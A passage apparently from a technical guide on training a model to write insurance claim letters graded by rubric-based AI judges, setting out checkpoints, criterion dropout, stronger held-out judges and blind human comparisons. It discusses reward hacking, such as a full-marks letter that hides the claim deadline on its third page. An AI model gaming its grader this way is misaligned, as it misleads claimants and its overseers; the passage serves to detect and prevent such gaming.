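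| Before training | Test candidate judges on deliberately damaged letters and measure exposure | None |
| During training | Hide 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, but always keep the one against inventions | None |
| During training | Every 25 steps, save the model, measure the self-internalization gap and have a stronger judge grade letters on held-out claims | None |
| After training | Compare the best saved model with the starting model, using other judges and no rubric | None |
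| After training | Have handlers compare the two models' letters on 100 new claims, without knowing which is which | 100 comparisons, high value |
| After training | Check 60 credited criteria from 60 of the new letters | 60 verdicts |

The insurer has only five criteria and always keeps at least three in use, so it can hide at most two at a time. If this makes training too noisy, the insurer should leave out dropout and rely on stopping early.

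Handlers' time is probably most useful before training. If a handler notices that a letter with full marks hides the deadline on its third page, the insurer can add a criterion to the rubric, and the judge will apply it to every letter from then on. At 256 letters per step, the judge would apply it 76,800 times in a run of 300 steps.

Human judgments are also hard to replace in the blind comparison, because people can object to things that neither the rubric nor the judges cover. If the handlers prefer the old letters, the insurer should ask them why, revise the rubric and train again. The next comparison should use 100 new claims, because the insurer will have tuned the rubric to the handlers' complaints about letters for the previous claims.
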